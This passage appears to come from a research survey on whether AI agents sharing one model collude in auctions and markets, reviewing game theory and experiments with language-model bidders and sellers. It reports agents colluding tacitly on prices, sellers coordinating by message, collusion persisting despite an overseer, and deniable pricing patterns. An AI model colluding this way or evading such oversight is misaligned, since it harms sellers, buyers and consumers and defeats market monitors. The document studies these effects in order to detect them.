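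The usual objection is that one person's choice cannot cause another's. The others may already have chosen, and defecting is better whatever they chose. Hofstadter replied with an analogy to arithmetic. Someone who corrects their answer to 507 divided by 13 from 49 to 39 does not change what others have written, but does have reason to revise their guess about it. When Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma to 20 acquaintances, with $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected, 14 defected. People have only weak grounds for assuming that others think as they do. That assumption is better supported for two copies of one model with the same prompt, although whether a choice should count as evidence about other choices is still disputed. The assumption is weaker when a company uses several models. Forlini reports that OpenAI routes different Dots tasks to different models.

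A copy's best bid also depends on what it assumes it has in common with the other copy. Suppose its user values the painting at 80. If it assumes only that a copy with the *same value* would make the same bid, honesty is still best, because the other user's value is almost certainly different. If it assumes that the other copy follows the *same rule*, and considers only rules that bid a fixed fraction of the value, it should bid 3/4 of the value. On the original scale from 0 to 1, a user with value v gets v³(a − 2a²/3) on average when both copies bid a fraction a. This is highest at a = 3/4 for every v, so the copies agree on the fraction even after they learn their users' values.

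In the median vote they would not agree, because a user at the end of the line does better if all copies are honest. Hofstadter discussed a similar temptation. Twenty people may each claim a prize, but nobody gets it if more than one person claims. The superrational plan is for each to roll a 20-sided die and claim only if one particular face comes up, which gives each person an almost 2% chance of winning. A person whose roll fails seems to lose nothing by claiming anyway. Hofstadter answers that anyone who would do so never really decided to follow the die. By the same standard, a copy must keep to the common rule even when the rule is bad for its own user's type.

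Copies can cooperate without superrationality if they can inspect one another. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit computer programs that can read each other's text. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most the mutual-defection payoff, so neither has a reason to switch.

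The same construction works in the auction. Each program bids 3/4 of its user's value if the other program is identical, and the full value otherwise. A user who switches to another program faces two honest bidders and gets at most 8.3 instead of 9.4. Bidding low is now an equilibrium between self-interested users, although the auction is still strategy-proof for anyone who submits a bid directly.

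Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others cannot stop them from getting. Some of these outcomes are bad, and being able to inspect programs does not by itself determine how the players will behave. Comparing the programs' text is also fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, therefore studies programs that run one another, so that they can treat two programs alike if those programs act alike.

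*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) requires much less transparency, because its agents see only a number that measures how different the two policies are. The paper also avoids the dispute about evidence and causes by analysing the choice of the people who select the policies, since those people face an ordinary game.

In one example, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Each player's policy cooperates if the difference it observes is at most its threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold by 0.1, their own policy defects 20% of the time, because its threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. The other policy defects 10% of the time, because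 only the observed difference has changed. The player gains 0.2 × 1 from defecting and loses 0.1 × 3 from the other's defections, so they are worse off by 0.1 on average.

Cooperation of this kind survives only if a user loses at least about twice as much when the other copy defects as they gain when their own does. In the auction, when both copies bid 3/4 of the value, a user loses 2.3 if the other copy switches to honest bidding and gains 1.4 if their own does, so cooperation fails. When both copies bid 90% of the value, the loss is 0.9 and the gain is only 0.24, so cooperation holds and each user gets 9.0 instead of the 8.3 from honest bidding. Partial similarity can therefore support mild collusion even when it can't support the most profitable kind.

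Agents do not easily learn this behaviour from scratch. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of small neural networks take turns learning the best response to each other in a more complex prisoner's dilemma. The 26 runs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents. Partial cooperation then survived in 26 of them, with an average payoff of −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

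### One owner behind many names

A shared policy is easy to confuse with *false-name bidding*, in which one participant enters a mechanism under several identities, as a single bidder could in the spectrum auction described earlier. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) showed that VCG is not *false-name-proof*, even though it is strategy-proof when each bidder has one name.

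A participant who uses several false names decides how many to create, keeps everything those names win and pays all their bills. Users of a shared policy are separate people with their own values, goods and bills, and the policy may benefit one at another's expense. Identity checks can stop false names, but every user of a shared policy would pass such a check.

A mechanism can resist false-name manipulation but not collusion between copies of one policy, or the reverse. A second-price auction for a single item is false-name-proof because an extra bid from the same owner can only raise the price the owner pays, yet two copies with separate users profit from bidding low. In a median vote where each voter's loss equals their distance from the outcome, three copies that make up the whole electorate have no reason to lie. However, a resident with two extra ballots could move the outcome to their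 own ideal point.

Uncertainty about other bids can deter an owner of false names from manipulating an auction. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) studies very cautious bidders. To compare two strategies, such a bidder ignores the cases in which both give the same payoff and compares their worst payoffs in the rest. Inflated bids fail this test because an unknown rival might bid just enough to make the owner win at a price above the items' value. Bids that understate the value fail too. Gafni and Tennenholtz prove that if every bidder is this cautious and bids come in discrete steps, VCG always produces the highest possible total value, even if bidders can use false names. An owner who knows all the other bids faces no such risk. The result also does not apply to a policy tuned for average payoffs, which accepts a loss in some cases if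 it gains more in others.

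## What do experiments show about AI agents built on the same model?

Most recent evidence on AI agents in markets comes from *language models*, systems such as GPT and Claude that read instructions in ordinary text and can answer with a bid or a price. An experiment may show that these agents follow a dominant strategy, coordinate without messages, or coordinate by sending messages.

### Do language models bid truthfully?

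In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran single auctions with three bidders that all used the same model. Each bidder had a private value between 0 and 49 and was told to maximise its expected profit. The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments.

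| Bidders | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | 0.1 |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before each decision, followed the dominant strategy of the second-price auction almost exactly, even though its three copies had a lot to gain from bidding low together. If all three had bid a tenth of their values, the same bidder would have won at a tenth of the price.

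GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama mostly bid too little in the second-price auction, whereas people tend to bid too much. The models' low bids probably came from confusion, although low bids by copies of one model may look like collusion. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) asked four older models to write a short plan before bidding against two rivals. The most common plan was to bid just below the bidder's value for the item to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

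Simpler rules and better explanations reduced these errors. In sealed-bid auctions, Gemma 3 bid an average of $5.30 below its value, but in an ascending auction, which is obviously strategy-proof, the shortfall was $0.30. Telling the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error across all four models from $3.20 to $1.95. Prompting them to think about their opponents raised that error from $3.16 to $3.93.

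Zhu and colleagues also had the models rank schools under deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools. On average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. The share fell to 0.2% when the instructions explained that a rejection only sends a student's application on to the next school.

Both studies test whether agents follow a dominant strategy. Neither compares copies of one model with a mixture of models, so neither can show how sharing a model affects the agents' behavior.

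### Bidders who meet again

When the same bidders meet repeatedly, each may hold back in one auction to avoid tougher competition in later ones. Economists call this *tacit collusion* if the bidders never discuss it. Strategy-proofness in each single auction does not rule it out.

Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied tacit collusion in repeated Dutch auctions, in which the price moves until somebody accepts it. Several language models decided when to accept payouts posted by a platform, without being able to communicate. In small auctions they kept payouts above the competitive level, but bidding became competitive as the number of bidders grew.

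A textbook calculation shows why collusion is harder to sustain with more bidders. Suppose n bidders take turns winning a surplus of 1, and each values a payoff in the next auction at δ times the same payoff today. Taking turns is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) to each bidder on average. Grabbing the surplus now is worth 1 but ends the arrangement. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if n is at most 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.75, the arrangement can include at most four bidders.

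### Sellers who can talk

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested whether sellers would coordinate by messaging each other. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. All ten traders were language models, with GPT-4.1 running the sellers, and they traded for 30 rounds. In 10 of the 20 sessions in the main comparison, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

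Messaging each other led sellers to ask for higher and increasingly similar prices, but it did not help them earn more over the whole session. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while total profit was $451 with messages and $613 without. The ranges of uncertainty overlap in both comparisons.

Pressure from the sellers' own side had a larger effect, raising the average price to $96.26 when the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins. An overseer who punished collusive messages lowered the average price to $86.24 when there was no such threat, but had almost no effect when there was one.

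Agrawal and colleagues also varied which models the five sellers used. The average price was $91.44 when all five used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all five used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three used GPT-4.1 and two used Claude. Mixing the models did not prevent coordination, and the mixed group earned the most.

### Two sellers with one model

In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyse mathematically how two sellers using the same model could arrive at high prices without exchanging messages. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, which changes when its developer retrains it. *Output fidelity* measures how closely its recommendations follow that tendency. If fidelity is below a critical level, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above that level, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and the model's initial tendency determines which one emerges.

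A simplified example, not Cao and Hu's model, shows how such a threshold can arise. Two sellers each get 1 if both charge a high price and 0 if both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other, the one who undercuts gets 2 and the other loses 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections, where charging the high price counts as cooperating.

In each period, the shared model favors the high price with probability θ and the low price otherwise. Each seller's recommendation independently matches the favored price with probability ρ and is the other price otherwise. Retraining raises θ if high-price recommendations have earned more on average than low-price ones, and lowers it if they have earned less.

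Charging the low price always gains a seller 1, while a high price from the other seller is always worth 2. High recommendations therefore earn more only if the other seller's chance of a high recommendation rises by more than 1/2 when a seller's own recommendation is high rather than low. With θ = 1/2, this difference is (2ρ − 1)², which exceeds 1/2 when ρ is above about 0.85. The difference is smaller for any other θ, so the model always drifts towards low prices when ρ is below that threshold.

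With ρ = 0.9, θ falls to zero if it starts below 0.17. If it starts higher, it settles at 0.83, and each seller charges the high price about 76% of the time. With ρ = 1, the sellers always get the same recommendation, so high prices earn 1, low prices earn 0, and θ rises to full collusion from any starting point between 0 and 1. Cao and Hu find the same pattern, including the occasional low prices, which they note give the sellers plausible deniability.

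They also find that if the model starts out leaning towards collusion, retraining it less often, on larger batches of data, makes collusion more certain. Larger batches average out the chance results that might otherwise push it back towards competition.

### How much does sharing a model matter?

Experiments with repeated pricing suggest that sharing a model is often not enough for AI agents to collude. Most follow the design of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), in which two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 periods. The sellers were told to maximise long-run profit and soon charged more than the competitive price. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar market with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They varied each agent's patience by telling it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

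| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted agent has little reason to give up profit now for higher prices later, and an agent that sees less of its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect and punish undercutting. Adding enough sellers ended collusion, as in the Dutch auctions, though three agents charged more than two. These results show that copies of one model can behave very differently when their goals or information differ, but they do not refute Cao and Hu, because nobody retrained the agents on the market's results.

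*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found a similar divergence among five firms of unequal size that all used GPT-4 to set their output. The larger firms held back output to keep the price up, while the smallest took advantage by producing more than the competitive amount.

Using different models does not guarantee competition either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) compared 11 combinations of four small models in markets with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT-5-nano captured none because their prices drifted above the most profitable level.

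On average, markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Only the market with one seller from each provider was significantly less collusive than the single-model average. Gemini tended to set a high price, which the others undercut slightly, so all of them could charge more than in a competitive market. Of the three models that captured any of the extra profit in single-model markets, Gemini got the smallest share in mixed markets.

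A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) separates the effect of a shared model from that of a shared history. Two GPT-6-Luna agents set prices for 30 periods in each of five markets, and collusion formed in three. The researchers then continued each of these three markets three times, for 10 periods each time. Across the three markets, prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods when both agents remained, in 9 when a fresh copy replaced one agent, and in 1 when fresh copies replaced both. The copies ran on the same model but lacked their predecessors' notes. The copies started with prices above the collusive range, so replacing the agents did not restore competition.

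Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how companies use the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices if they saw the full history, including rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and periodically set the probability of charging each price, moved towards competition when they faced one another.

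### Why learning algorithms can miss a dominant strategy

Unlike a language model, which can read the rules and work out that honesty is best, simpler learning algorithms only try actions and record the resulting payoffs. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how two such algorithms can keep returning to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, although defection is a dominant strategy and neither algorithm is programmed to collude.

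Each algorithm keeps an estimate of what every action earns, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another at random. It updates only the estimate for the action it has just used. In the pricing game above, the cycle works as follows:

1. While both sellers charge the high price, each estimates its value at about 1.
2. One seller occasionally tries the low price and earns 2. Its estimate for the low price rises until it switches.
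3. The other seller now loses money at the high price and soon switches too. Both earn 0, so their estimates for the low price fall.
4. Neither has tried the high price much since the switch, so its estimate is still fairly close to 1. Both return to it, and the cycle starts again.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The algorithms experiment independently, but their estimates become linked because each one's payoff depends on what both do. This link produces coordination that requires neither messages nor the threat of punishment.

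The remedy is to tell each algorithm what the actions it did not choose would have earned, so that it can update all its estimates at the same speed. The low price earns 2 instead of 1 against a high price, and 0 instead of −1 against a low price. The estimate for the low price therefore ends up 1 higher whatever the other seller does, and both algorithms learn to charge it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that learn about all actions equally fast avoid dominated strategies, and they identify the least feedback that a strategy-proof mechanism must provide. In a second-price auction, for example, an algorithm needs only the highest rival bid to work out what any other bid would have earned.

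Auction rules also affect how agents bid. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) found that two learning algorithms settled on low bids in repeated first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. The paper attributes the difference to second-price auctions giving a bidder the same payoff for every bid above the rival's.

Bichler and colleagues' simulations support the case for feedback. In markets where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, pairs of algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate forgone profits reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs without this information typically took about 600,000.

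### Telling agents that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate when they learn that their counterpart is similar to them. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Each model made every decision 10 times.

When the instructions did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected. When given a similarity score, six of them went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers when the score was 80%, its highest rate, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

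The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. As the score rose, more of them used Hofstadter's superrational argument that similar players will make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues model this with a *similarity equilibrium*, in which an agent considering a change expects its counterpart to make the same change with probability b. In the pricing game above, undercutting gains 1 but loses 2 with probability b, so cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/2. In the two-copy auction from the previous section, if each copy can bid either its value or 3/4 of it, the same calculation shows that the low bids are stable when b is at least about 0.58.

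However, similarity scores may be unreliable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated even when told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that rated their own similarity to others usually gave high scores, even when their answers to difficult test questions differed widely. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, varied both whether agents shared a model and whether they were told so. They asked 16 models to name, for instance, a city or a letter, and rewarded them for either matching another player's answer or avoiding it. When rewarded for matching, copies of one model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs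 of different models matched less often than copies did in both cases. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect on average.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise finds that knowing they share an identity can help copies of a model when they need to act alike, but not when they need to take different roles. The benefit does not reliably extend from pairs to larger teams. This suggests that copies bidding in an auction may find it easier to all lower their bids than to choose one member to win while the others stay out.

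### The missing experiment

Most studies of collusion between AI agents concern repeated pricing, where agents can reward and punish one another. Few vary only whether the agents share a model, and none described here does so in a one-shot, strategy-proof mechanism.

| Study | Single round | Dominant strategy | Compares copies with mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, second-price auction | yes | yes | no |
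| Zhu and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Kundu and colleagues | yes | yes | mainly varies the stated similarity |
| Ballestero and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Agrawal and colleagues | no | no | yes |
| Lee | no | no | yes |

Kundu and colleagues come closest, but their players all face the same known payoffs and have no private values to report.

A suitable experiment could use a single second-price auction with two AI agents and one scripted bidder that always bids its true value. All three would draw independent values between 0 and 100. Each agent would be instructed to maximise its own user's profit, and the agents could not exchange messages or see results from earlier auctions. The researchers would vary whether the two agents used the same model and, separately, whether their instructions stated that they did.

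Researchers would first need to check that each model bids honestly against scripted rivals. Otherwise, low bids might again reflect confusion about the payment rule. They should also compare the average of same-model pairs (A–A and B–B) with mixed pairs (A–B), so that a model that always bids low is not mistaken for evidence that agents sharing a model collude.

If copies adopted the 3/4 rule from the previous section, the seller's average revenue would fall from 50 to about 41. An experiment with about 90 auctions in each condition would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Comparing each bid with the bidder's value should reveal smaller effects.

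The researchers could run the same agents with a posted price and unlimited supply, where copies gain nothing by refusing together. If copies still refused profitable purchases, they would be making a mistake rather than coordinating. The researchers could also train one set of agents to maximize each user's own profit and another to maximize the users' joint profit. This would show whether copies bid low because they expect each other to do the same or because their developer trained them to.
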